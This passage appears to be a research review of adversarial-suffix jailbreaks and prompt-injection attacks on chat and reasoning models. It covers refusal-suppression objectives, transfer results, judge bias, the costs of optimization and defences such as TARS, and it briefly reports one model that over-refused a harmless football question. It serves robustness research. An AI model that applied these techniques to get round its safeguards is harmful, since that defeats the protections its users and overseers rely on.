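Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, built the refusal direction into the objective. Their method, IRIS, minimizes

L(s) = −(1 − β) · log p(t | x, s) + β · Σ (r̂ · h)²

The first term is GCG's loss. In the second, h is the model's activations at the last input token, summed over all layers, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. The second term is large when the activations lie far along the refusal direction, so the search favours suffixes that suppress refusal as well as those that make the target string likely. The weight β balances the two terms.

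Huang and colleagues minimized this objective with two search algorithms, GCG and AutoDAN. AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak and alters it by evolutionary search, so its prompts stay closer to ordinary language. With GCG, the extra term raised the success rate against Llama-3-8B, the model the suffixes were optimized against, from 2% to 58%.

For the transfer test, the researchers made 50 suffixes on Llama-3-8B alone, one for each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They picked the suffix that worked on the most of those requests and appended it to 50 new requests. Each target model gave one reply per request, with random sampling turned off. The model Llama Guard 2 labeled each reply safe or unsafe, and the researchers corrected some of its errors by hand. In a more generous count, they tried all 50 suffixes on each new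 request and recorded a success if any worked. The table gives the results for the AutoDAN version of IRIS.

| Model | Reasons before answering | One suffix | Any of 50 suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | No | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | No | 76% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | No | 52% | not reported |
| deepseek-chat | No | 80% | 98% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 54% | 88% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 48% | 82% |
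| o3-mini | Yes | 66% | 78% |
| deepseek-reasoner | Yes | 90% | 100% |

OpenAI's three reasoning models resisted the single suffix better than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4, an older model that doesn't reason, did about as well as o1-mini and o1-preview, and DeepSeek's reasoning service did slightly worse than its ordinary one. With only 50 requests, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 67%, and the ten-point gap between the two DeepSeek services is a difference of five requests. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds little robustness. Their data fit that conclusion but include no pair of models that differ only in reasoning.

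A good part of these success rates comes from choosing the best of 50 suffixes. The chosen suffix succeeded on 76% of requests for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4. When each suffix was used only on the request it came from, IRIS succeeded on 54% and 14%. The paper is not fully clear on how the best suffix was chosen. Its earlier experiments define the best suffix separately for each pair of source and target models, which would require querying the target, but its cost figures for the commercial models imply that the choice required no such queries.

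### Filters, judges and tries on o1-mini

OpenAI also ran an input filter in front of o1, which blocked some prompts before the model saw them. It hardly affected the 54% for o1-mini, because it blocked the chosen suffix on only 2 of the 50 requests, and the model itself refused most of the rest of the failures. Over all 50 suffixes and 50 requests the picture was different:

| Outcome on o1-mini | Attempts |
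|---|---|
| Blocked by the filter | 1,023 |
| Refused by the model | 939 |
| Successful | 538 |
| Total | 2,500 |

The filter stopped 41% of attempts, and 36% of those that reached the model succeeded. The measured rates for o1-mini therefore reflect both the model and the filter, and attacks would probably have succeeded more often against the model alone. Huang and colleagues give no such breakdown for o3-mini or DeepSeek.

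The same counts show how much the number of suffixes tried matters. An average suffix succeeded on 21.5% of attempts, the chosen suffix succeeded on 54% of requests, and at least one of the 50 suffixes succeeded on 88%. If the attempts had been independent, 50 of them with a 21.5% success rate would have broken practically every request. Instead, every suffix failed on six of the 50 requests, which means the successes were concentrated on requests where o1-mini was already inclined to comply.

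The measured success rate also depends on the judge. On HarmBench, a different collection of 200 requests, Huang and colleagues graded o1-mini's replies with two judges. With the single suffix, Llama Guard 2 counted 36% as successes and HarmBench's own classifier counted 43%. When a request counted as a success if any of 50 suffixes worked, the figures were 86% for Llama Guard 2 and 71% for HarmBench's classifier. They regard Llama Guard's figures as lower bounds because it missed some harmful replies that they found by reading. Llama Guard also doesn't measure whether a reply is useful. One printed success against o3-mini is a made-up specification for a mind-reading machine, which a StrongREJECT-style judge might score differently.

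### Gibberish transferred much less

None of the rates for reasoning models in the IRIS table come from gibberish. Huang and colleagues ran plain GCG on one reasoning model, o3-mini, and compared it with three other attacks. Like IRIS, SCAV uses the source model's activations, and it also builds on AutoDAN. A request counts as broken in these figures if any of 50 suffixes worked.

| Target model | Plain GCG | AutoDAN | SCAV | IRIS with AutoDAN |
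|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 70% | 92% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 68% | 92% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 38% | 80% | 78% |

GCG's 0% success rate on o3-mini is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because its suffixes already almost never worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which answer immediately. OpenAI changed a good deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and whatever stopped the gibberish suffixes on GPT-4o could also have stopped them on o3-mini. AutoDAN gives a better hint that o3-mini is harder to break, since its success rate fell from about 70% to 38%. Refusal suppression then recovered most of that loss.

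Huang and colleagues tested a gibberish version of IRIS on ordinary models but report no result for it on a reasoning model. The gibberish version reached 22% on GPT-4o and 86% on GPT-3.5-Turbo with a single suffix, so adding refusal suppression makes gibberish transfer better, but not as well as text that starts from a human's jailbreak. Gibberish can affect o3-mini in other ways. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that strings optimized on open models to lengthen reasoning also lengthened o3-mini's output.

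Suffixes from more resistant source models may transfer better on average, but the plain GCG results contain the exception mentioned earlier. The best single suffix from Mistral-7B v0.1, which has weak safety training, worked on 92% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the best one from the more resistant Llama-3-8B worked on 50%. On GPT-4o, no source model produced a suffix that worked on more than 6%.

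### Ready-made suffixes on pairs of models

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same family. It used garak, an open-source tool that runs sets of attack prompts, called probes, against a model and scores the outputs. The 35 probes covered seven kinds of attack. One probe consisted of ready-made adversarial suffixes, and another was TAP, in which a language model writes a readable jailbreak and refines it over several rounds. The table shows the results for both.

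| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Suffixes, ordinary | Suffixes, reasoning | TAP, ordinary | TAP, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 47.4% | 3.7% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B → QwQ-32B | 0.0% | 42.3% | 40.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B → Llama-Nemotron-49B | 23.1% | 0.0% | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Average of the three | 7.7% | 29.9% | 30.8% | 63.0% |

On average, suffixes worked about four times as often on the reasoning models as on the ordinary ones. Over all 35 probes, though, the reasoning models were slightly safer, with an attack success rate of 42.5% against 45.5%, mostly because they complied less with requests for malware and for web pages carrying malicious scripts.

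The average for suffixes is weak evidence for a general effect of reasoning because it rests on one probe and three pairs of models, one of which goes the other way. Krishna and colleagues sampled each prompt three times but do not state how many prompts the probe contains. The smallest number of outputs that fits all three nonzero rates is 78, which would be 26 prompts sampled three times each. If so, gaps of more than 40 points are too large to be chance, but they may not generalize, since a probe made from a few fixed strings may show little more than how those strings interact with these six models.

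The models in each pair also differ in more than reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in programming, while QwQ is a general reasoning model. Nemotron is NVIDIA's smaller, modified version of Meta's Llama, with its own safety training. Even the two DeepSeek models were trained separately after their shared starting point.

Krishna and colleagues also don't report how often each model answered the same requests without a suffix, so R1's 47.4% could include requests it would have answered anyway. They count only full compliance as a success, but they don't describe the rule garak used to score the suffix outputs. Phrase matching, for example, would count off-topic answers as successes, and Yamaguchi and colleagues saw suffixes cause such answers.

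### Does trying to make sense of the suffix explain it?

Krishna and colleagues suggest that ordinary models ignore strange trailing text, while reasoning models try to make sense of everything in the prompt and so act on the suffix. This idea is reasonable and fits the results for QwQ and R1, but not for Nemotron. No suffix worked on Nemotron, although it also reasons before it answers, while suffixes worked in 23.1% of attempts on its ordinary counterpart, which should have ignored them. Krishna and colleagues suppose that Nemotron parses instructions more robustly and discards malicious suffixes. They didn't test this, and adding it lets the explanation fit any result.

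Another problem with the idea is that GCG suffixes work on chat models whether or not anyone can interpret the text, and they are not hidden instructions for a model to follow.

TAP prompts are fluent English with nothing strange to decode, yet they gave the same pattern, with R1 and QwQ much worse than their counterparts and Nemotron better. So whatever made R1 and QwQ vulnerable to these two attacks probably isn't specific to gibberish. The obvious candidate is a difference in safety training, since DeepSeek and Qwen may have done less than NVIDIA to preserve refusals while teaching their models to reason. This is also a conjecture, and it would predict that R1 and QwQ comply more often with all kinds of harmful requests, but they complied less often than their counterparts with the malware requests.

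### How both studies can be right

Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning models were somewhat more resistant than its newer ordinary models. Krishna and colleagues found that two of three reasoning models were much less resistant than ordinary models. The studies overlap only on DeepSeek, whose reasoning model was easier to break than its ordinary model in both. IRIS succeeded 90% of the time against the reasoning model and 80% against the ordinary one. The ready-made suffixes succeeded 47.4% of the time against the reasoning model and never against the ordinary one.

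The studies found gaps of different sizes between ordinary and reasoning models, and the strength of the attack may explain most of that difference. Ball and colleagues modelled success with a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success rise with the suffix's push. As an invented example, suppose the log-odds equal the push minus the model's resistance, which is 4 for the ordinary model and 1 for the reasoning model. A weak suffix with a push of 1 succeeds on 5% of requests to the ordinary model and 50% to the reasoning model, while a strong suffix with a push of 5 succeeds on 73% and 98%. The gap is 45 points with the weak suffix and 25 with the strong one, although the models are the same. IRIS used a purpose-built objective and the best of 50 suffixes, whereas the garak probe used fixed strings that nobody had tuned for these targets. The garak study was therefore more likely to expose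 differences between models and less likely to show how far an attacker could get.

The two studies also used different baselines. Huang and colleagues compared o1-mini, which has a filter in front of it, with GPT-4o-mini, which was trained differently. Krishna and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same family. Neither study tested the same model with reasoning on and off.

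### Does a fixed position undercount transfer?

Nearly all these tests put the optimized tokens after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested whether position matters. They ran GCG on five chat models of about seven billion parameters, using 100 AdvBench requests and optimizing the tokens as either a prefix or a suffix. They then tried each string in both positions on all five models, used GPT-4 to judge the results, and counted a success if either position worked.

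Moving the suffix often made the attack more successful, but only against some target models. Suffixes from Llama-2 worked against Vicuna on 24% of requests when placed at the end of the prompt, and on 73% when success at either position counted. For suffixes from Mistral, the figures were 19% and 63%. Against Llama-2 or Qwen2.5, trying the second position added at most one percentage point, whichever model the suffix came from.

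| Target model | Gain from counting both positions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vicuna | 4 to 49 |
| Mistral | 0 to 15 |
| DeepSeek 7B chat | 1 to 9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Llama-2 | 0 to 1 |

Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that testing suffixes in a fixed position underestimates transfer, which is true for Vicuna, at least. But testing a second position also gives the attack a second try, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A fair control would be to try a different string in the original position. Ball and colleagues noted that Vicuna also answers some harmful questions with no suffix, so it may take little to make it answer others.

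The zeros in the garak probe and the 0% for GCG on o3-mini might therefore be too low, because the researchers tried only one arrangement of the tokens in each test. Judging by Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, trying more arrangements would probably raise the success rate only slightly on models that already resisted strongly. However, none of the five models is a reasoning model, and nobody in these studies rearranged the tokens on one.

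The study is also relevant to the idea that distance from the answer weakens a suffix. When the adversarial tokens were placed before the request, the model's output attended more to the request than to those tokens in most layers, and the attack still worked. An optimized string can evidently succeed without dominating the attention of later tokens, which Ben-Tov and colleagues found to be important for suffixes. However, the distance here was only the length of a request, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

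### Newer models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GCG strings on newer models, including several that reason. It studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, so the model only had to follow the attacker's instruction, without having to produce forbidden content. In this attack, an AI agent with access to tools such as email or a bank account reads a document in which the attacker has planted an instruction, with optimized gibberish before and after it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction, which a program checks by inspecting the result, so no judge is needed.

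They optimized the strings on Qwen3-4B, some for a single task and others to work across many. They kept 20 combinations of user task and attacker task on which the strings had worked on that model, then tested the same strings unchanged on larger models.

| Target model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
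| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The two versions of Qwen3-235B are the closest these studies come to a matched pair. The thinking version was harder to attack by 3 and 7 points, which Hofer and colleagues interpret as modest extra robustness, but with 20 task combinations the difference could be noise. Part of every Qwen figure may also come from the readable instruction rather than the gibberish suffix. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about a quarter of the time in one of the four test environments and a fifth of the time in another.

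How well the strings transferred depended far more on model family than on whether the model reasoned. They kept much of their effectiveness within the Qwen family and lost nearly all of it outside. The test included no non-reasoning counterparts of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the low success rates on those models can't be attributed to reasoning. Token position also mattered. On one set of tasks with Qwen3-4B, tokens on both sides of the instruction succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 8% when the same number were all placed before it and 3% when they were all placed after it.

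Although transferred attacks failed against GPT-5, attacks optimized directly against it sometimes succeeded. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP against GPT-5 using only its replies, and about 5% of attempts succeeded. When they ran the optimization four separate times for each universal attack, at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of the task combinations.

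## Why is it hard to optimize a suffix against a reasoning model's final answer?

Tests with suffixes borrowed from other models give only a lower bound on what an attacker could do. When a reasoning model's weights are public, as with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, an attacker can optimize a suffix against it directly. But GCG needs a loss that it can compute thousands of times. The attacker's real goal is a harmful final answer, and no one can compute the loss for that goal when the model reasons first. Researchers therefore optimize a substitute loss, and their choice of substitute affects how much they can conclude from a failed attack.

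### The sum over reasoning texts

For a chat model, GCG can compute p(t | x, s) in a single run, because the target string t comes straight after the prompt. In a reasoning model, a reasoning text comes first, and the attacker doesn't know which one the model will write. Write z for one possible reasoning text, including the marker that ends it. The probability that the final answer opens with the target is then

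p(t | x, s) = Σ p(z | x, s) · p(t | x, s, z)

where the sum runs over every z the model could write. Each term multiplies the chance that the model writes this reasoning by the chance that the target follows it. The earlier formula a·b + (1 − a)·c is the same kind of sum, with all the reasoning texts sorted into two groups.

The probability of a final answer is a sum over every reasoning text the model could write before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Developers face the same sum when they train a reasoning model to make a correct answer more likely, however the model reaches it. *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) calls direct optimization of the sum intractable because the number of possible reasoning paths grows exponentially, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the sum's gradient intractable too.

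An attacker could instead estimate the sum by sampling a few reasoning texts from the model and averaging p(t | x, s, z) over them. This works if the target is reasonably likely after a good share of the texts. But if only one reasoning text in a thousand leads the model to comply, ten samples will contain no such text 99% of the time, so nearly all candidate suffixes will score about equally badly and the search will have no basis for choosing among them.

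The suffix also appears in both factors. Swapping one of its tokens changes how likely the target is after a given reasoning text, and it changes which reasoning texts the model tends to write. Samples drawn under the old suffix therefore don't represent the new one. The gradient has a part for each effect:

∇ log p(t | x, s) = Σ w(z) · [∇ log p(z | x, s) + ∇ log p(t | x, s, z)]

Here w(z) is the share of the total that the reasoning text z contributes. The first term in the brackets shows how to make z more likely, and the second shows how to make the target more likely once the model has written z. Optimization is hard because the weights are large only for reasoning texts that already tend to lead to the target, and a model that refuses reliably hardly ever writes those.

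### Fixing one reasoning text

The simplest way around the sum is to keep one term of it. The attacker lets the model write one reasoning text, z*, freezes it, and minimizes

L(s) = −log p(t | x, s, z*)

GCG can compute the loss on the final answer if the reasoning is held fixed, as it would for a chat model with a longer input. This loss measures whether a suffix can change the answer after that particular reasoning. In a normal run, though, the model writes new reasoning in response to the suffix, so a suffix with a very low loss can still get only refusals.

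The attacker could also try to make the model reproduce z*, but that lengthens the target from 20 tokens to more than 1,000. Even if a suffix gave each of 1,020 tokens a probability of 0.99, the model would write the whole text only about once in 28,000 runs.

*When LLMs Copy to Think* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of how much such simplifications can differ from a real attack. In its experiment, a user asks a reasoning model to analyze outside code in which an attacker has replaced a function name with an optimized string, the trigger. Reasoning models tend to copy names from code into their reasoning, and the researchers wanted the copied trigger to cause a fault at that point. They tried to cause five faults, none of them a jailbreak: endless repetition, a premature end to the output, a premature end to the thinking, a needless refusal, and a false report that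 the code is vulnerable.

One paper's full objective sums the loss over every instruction a user might give and every text the model might write before it copies the trigger. Since an attacker can't list all of these, the paper defines four easier versions and tests them on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Instructions | Reasoning texts | Where the trigger changes during the search | Outcome |
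|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Only in the reasoning | All five faults |
| 1 | 1 | In the code and the reasoning | Three of five faults, about six hours for a case |
| 1 | 25 | In the code and the reasoning | Not run, estimated at 80 days |
| 25 | 25 | In the code and the reasoning | Not run, estimated at over 8,000 days |

The version in the first row succeeded most often but least resembles a real attack. Its search changes the trigger in the reasoning but not in the code, so the reasoning contains a string that the model supposedly copied from the code but never saw there. When the trigger had to be the same in both places, Li and colleagues could no longer make the model end its output or its thinking early. One piece of reasoning still stayed fixed in that version, so the three remaining successes don't establish that the triggers would work on a fresh run.

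An AI agent that writes out its steps before using a tool takes different steps on different runs, so a suffix optimized on one run may fit only that run. In *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore average the gradient over several runs. Averaging over several reasoning texts should also help with reasoning models, but the paper used ordinary instruction-tuned models, whose written steps are probably much shorter than the reasoning of a model like R1.

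### Aiming at the opening of the reasoning

The attacker can avoid the sum over reasoning traces by placing the target before any reasoning. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* when they tested TARS, their recipe for training models to reason about safety. They considered it infeasible to aim GCG at the final answer because the reasoning sometimes exceeds 1,000 tokens. Instead, they optimized suffixes to make the model start a harmful answer immediately after the marker that opens the reasoning. No unknown text comes before the target, so the loss can be computed exactly and takes no more computation than for a chat model.

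This loss measures whether a suffix can make the model write an answer where its reasoning should be. Kim and colleagues describe outputs in which the optimizer achieved this but the attack still failed. In some, the model wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, closed the reasoning, and then gave a safe final answer. In others, it produced the opening words of the target and immediately refused. They also describe outputs in which the model never closed its reasoning and never considered anything harmful.

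Kim and colleagues graded only the text after the end-of-reasoning marker, or the whole output if there was no marker. A harmful answer inside the reasoning followed by a safe final answer therefore counts as a successful defence.

Targeting the start of the reasoning also makes it hard to compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues targeted the start of the answer when they attacked a model trained without reasoning, as GCG was designed to do, but the start of the reasoning when they attacked TARS. Both attacks used the same amount of computation, but the attack was better suited to the ordinary model, so some of the advantage of reasoning could come from that mismatch. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more computation or a better target would strengthen the attack on TARS, though they expect such changes to strengthen attacks on the comparison models too.

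They suggest choosing a target that is the start of a reasoning text leading to a harmful answer. Such a target fits the model better, but someone has to know which openings lead to harmful answers. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' identity-theft example, two similar openings had opposite effects, which suggests that this is hard to guess by reading.

A target-string loss also doesn't penalize the model for retracting its answer later, as *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) points out. That study used GCG to make models adopt an answer planted in a document. Adding a loss term to push the models away from their original answer, an obvious fix, lowered the success rate from 99.6% to about 82% and made no difference on follow-up questions. The study didn't use reasoning models, which have much more room to retract an answer.

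### Scoring whole outputs with a judge

Both of these substitutes need a target string. *OverThink* (2025), a study of attacks that make models think longer, rules out GCG for its own purposes because no particular string represents the goal. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, removed the need for one by optimizing the judge's verdict. Their objective is the expected harmfulness of the output,

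E[h(y)] = Σ p(y | x, s) · h(y)

where y is a complete output and h(y) is a judge model's score between 0 and 1. If y includes the reasoning text as well as the answer and the judge grades the answer, this is exactly what an attacker wants.

REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, gives the gradient as an average over sampled outputs, each weighted by its score:

∇ E[h(y)] = E[h(y) · ∇ log p(y | x, s)]

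Geisler and colleagues kept GCG's search procedure but changed the objective. They compare each sample's score with the average of the others, so the search moves towards outputs that are more harmful than the rest and away from less harmful ones. The table gives success rates on 200 HarmBench requests, with one suffix per request.

| Model | GCG with a target string | GCG with judge scores |
|---|---|---|
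| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B with a circuit-breaker defence | 2% | 23% |

The search gets little signal at the start because a model that always refuses produces only outputs that score near zero. Geisler and colleagues addressed this by including the target string among the samples and keeping any harmful output that appeared. On Llama 3, adding a random sample to the target string left the success rate about the same, at 36%. Keeping a harmful output once one had appeared raised it to 56%, and adding the model's single most likely output raised it to 73%. The method therefore depends a good deal on finding a first harmful output, which a very cautious model may not produce.

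Xu and colleagues show that this approach is closely related to the target-string one. They prove that

∇ log E[h(y)] = E[∇ log p(y | x, s)], with y drawn in proportion to p(y | x, s) · h(y)

So each step that follows the judge's scores is equivalent to a step of ordinary target-string optimization, with fresh targets drawn from outputs that are both likely and harmful. The earlier weights w(z) are the special case where the judge checks only whether the answer begins with the target. In practice, these targets are hard to sample, again because harmful outputs are rare when the search begins.

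Judge scores can also overstate an attack's success. The optimizer favors any response the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong, and in the GCG experiments the same judge guided the search and graded the results. Geisler and colleagues read examples and saw no systematic problem. Their experiments with projected gradient descent, a different search method, are a better check because one judge guided the search and another graded the results. Success still rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma 7B, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2. Both judges come from HarmBench, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

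To save computation, Geisler and colleagues also cut outputs off at 128 tokens during the search. This limitation matters more for reasoning models, which they did not test. A chat model has usually shown by then whether it will comply, but a reasoning model would often still be thinking, so the judge would score the start of its reasoning instead of its answer. Letting every sample run to the end solves that problem but makes each step take far longer.

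### What one step costs

Suppose the request and suffix take up 80 tokens, the target 20, and the reasoning 1,000, and GCG tests 100 candidate suffixes per step. Testing them would mean processing 110,000 tokens per step with the reasoning included, compared with 10,000 without it. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the gradient calculation.

| What the attacker computes | Tokens per candidate | Tokens per step |
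|---|---|---|
| Chat model, target at the start of the answer | 80 + 20 = 100 | 10,000 |
| Reasoning model, target at the start of the reasoning | 80 + 20 = 100 | 10,000 |
| Reasoning model, one fixed reasoning text, then the target | 80 + 1,000 + 20 = 1,100 | 110,000 |
| Reasoning model, ten new reasoning texts per candidate, each followed by the target | 80 + 10 × 1,020 = 10,280 | 1,028,000 |

Fixing one reasoning text multiplies the work by 11, and estimating the real sum with ten samples multiplies it by about 103. The second figure understates the delay because the model has to write new reasoning one token at a time, which takes 1,000 passes in a row. It can process a fixed text in one pass, since all the tokens are already there.

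Reusing earlier computation doesn't help much either, because the suffix comes before the reasoning, and changing one of its tokens changes the model's activations for all the text that follows. Li and colleagues say this is why each case took them six hours. For every new trigger, they had to recompute everything between the trigger in the code and its copy in the reasoning.

Their longer estimates come from adapting GCG's universal procedure, whose running time grows with the square of the number of prompts. The 80-day estimate can be roughly reconstructed from the six-hour figure. If the search adds 25 reasoning texts one at a time and each stage takes six hours per text, the total is 6 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 1,950 hours, or 81 days. The same calculation for all 625 combinations of instruction and reasoning gives nearly 49,000 days, so the estimate of over 8,000 days must rest on some further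 assumption.

These estimates are for one graphics processor and a very small model. GCG can test its candidates in parallel, so 80 processors might cut 80 days to about one, which is within reach of a large company. Kim and colleagues' "infeasible" is also a judgement without a time estimate, made by researchers who trained each of their models on four processors in five to ten hours. They give a larger search space as one reason, but a reasoning model has the same number of possible suffixes as a chat model. Each suffix could lead to more outputs, so testing it takes more work.

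### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable, provided the judge is right and the model refuses the plain request, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker optimized the wrong objective. Geisler and colleagues warn that low success rates with a target string can lead researchers to grossly overestimate robustness. GCG broke Llama 3 8B on 35% of requests when it optimized for a target string and on 73% with a different objective.

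Against the defended version, the standard objective had a 2% success rate, so a researcher who tried nothing else might have called the defence nearly perfect. Using judge scores gave 23%, and starting the search from harmful outputs found in earlier attacks on the undefended model gave 50%. The 50% figure covers only the requests on which those earlier attacks had worked, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

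Geisler and colleagues call the target-string loss "inconsistent" because a lower loss doesn't reliably make a stronger attack, which Zhou and colleagues also found. In one of Geisler and colleagues' examples, the suffix gave the target a probability above 60%, and Gemma still completed the reply harmlessly. When the target is the opening of a reasoning model's reasoning, much more text separates it from the final answer, so the loss probably predicts the outcome even less well. None of these studies measured this by running several objectives against the same reasoning model.

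Li and colleagues failed to optimize a trigger that works across instructions, but one they had written by hand caused endless repetition under three different instructions in the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama. Triggers that generalize evidently exist, but the search was too slow to look for them.

GCG's success rate also depends on how it is implemented. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published rates on Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88%. Its own version of GCG did about as well as the plain request on Gemma and Llama-3.1, and it suggests that its early-stopping rule may have weakened the attack slightly.

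Some evaluators avoid the loss by using attacks that need only the model's replies. PAIR, which produces readable jailbreaks as TAP does, can work on the final answer directly, and Kim and colleagues showed its judge only that answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used PAIR as its adaptive attack on small models taught to reason about safety rules. The training cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 68% on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and from 68% to 18% on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. These results cover readable jailbreaks, and a model that resists those might still have a weakness that only gradients can find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) combined gradient, reinforcement-learning, search-based and human attacks, and reported that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

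GCG remains a common test for reasoning models. *SAVeR²* (2026) presents a method for training them to be safer and tests it against GCG, PAIR and TAP. A low GCG success rate is easier to interpret when the paper also reports how often the optimizer reached its target. Suppose researchers optimize 100 suffixes to make a model begin its reasoning with a chosen opening, and five lead to a harmful final answer. If 70 suffixes produced that opening, the model usually recovers from it, although another opening might work better for the attacker. If only six did, the search mostly failed, and the experiment barely tested whether the model recovers.

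## How well do suffixes optimized directly against reasoning models work?

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers ran GCG on a reasoning model's own weights, and the suffixes usually had little effect. When judges scored the content of the responses, GCG succeeded about 10% of the time against a small model trained to reason about safety, and 4% of the time against gpt-oss-20b. It reached 46% on one distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, but that model already answered 32% of similar harmful requests without a suffix. These attacks were close to standard GCG, so the figures are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could do.

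### How TARS learned to reason about safety

The most detailed of these experiments is on TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that doesn't reason, in two rounds. In the first, it learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had R1 respond four times to each of 1,000 harmful requests, with reasoning and an answer each time, and trained on the roughly 3,600 examples left after they removed empty ones. They kept unsafe examples because they wanted the model to learn to think at length, and they stopped training early so that its reasoning would stay varied.

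In the second round, reinforcement learning strengthened whatever earned a reward:

reward = format × safety (for harmful requests)

reward = format × helpfulness (for harmless requests)

The format term is 1 if the output opens and closes its reasoning properly and 0 otherwise. An automatic moderation service rates the final answer for hate, violence and other kinds of harm. The safety term is 1 if the worst rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the worst rating. A separate model rates helpfulness. Both ratings cover the final answer and not the reasoning, so the reward never penalizes harmful reasoning itself.

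The harmless requests were necessary. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful requests alone, the model learned that a short refusal always gets rewarded. Asked how to shoot a goal in football, it cited the risk of players getting hurt and refused. They therefore mixed in ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Many of the harmful requests came from an automated attacker that rewrote prompts in twelve styles to find weaknesses in the model while it was still being trained. One of the styles was gibberish, so TARS may have trained on some noisy text before anyone ran GCG on it.

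Three comparison models started from the same small Qwen model and used the same requests and about the same amount of training. The first kept imitating R1's reasoning instead of doing reinforcement learning. The second learned from pairs of better and worse responses, with reasoning. The third had the same reinforcement learning as TARS but never wrote reasoning, so it is the closest match for testing what reasoning adds. The researchers trained each type on five mixtures of requests, from 10% to 90% harmful.

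### GCG and PAIR against TARS

Kim and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench's 400 harmful behaviours and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the responses. They report the defence success rate, the share of attacks that fail. Because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly, they also measured how often each model answered harmless questions that sound harmful.

TARS gave the best combination of safety and helpfulness, averaged over GCG, PAIR and two other attacks. It also outperformed Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model more than five times its size, and larger models with a circuit-breaker defence, which disrupts a model's activations when it begins to produce harmful content.

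GCG targeted the start of the reasoning, while PAIR's readable jailbreaks targeted the final answer. The table compares TARS with the imitation model, both trained on an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests.

| Attack and measure | TARS | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: outputs that close their reasoning | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| GCG: defence success among those outputs | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| GCG: defence success when the reasoning never closes | 83.8% | 78.9% |
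| PAIR: outputs that close their reasoning | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| PAIR: defence success among those outputs | 94.5% | 73.0% |

Weighting the two GCG groups by their size gives an overall attack success rate of about 10% for TARS and 18% for the imitation model. Under PAIR, the rates are about 6% for TARS and 26% to 31% for the imitation model. So GCG's gibberish suffixes broke TARS somewhat more often than PAIR's plain-English prompts did, while the opposite was true for the imitation model.

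GCG also broke TARS's output format much more often than the imitation model's. Nearly a third of TARS's outputs never ended their reasoning section, and these accounted for about half of the successful attacks. For the imitation model, about 8% of outputs never ended it. Kim and colleagues don't suggest a reason for this difference. Reinforcement learning may have made TARS's output depend more on how it starts, but they didn't test this.

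TARS did best under both GCG and PAIR. The imitation model did better than the model without reasoning under GCG but worse under PAIR. As described earlier, GCG's target suited the model without reasoning best, a mismatch that PAIR doesn't have. The reversal suggests that the imitation model's advantage under GCG came at least partly from this mismatch. TARS kept its advantage under PAIR, so its reasoning probably did add some protection.

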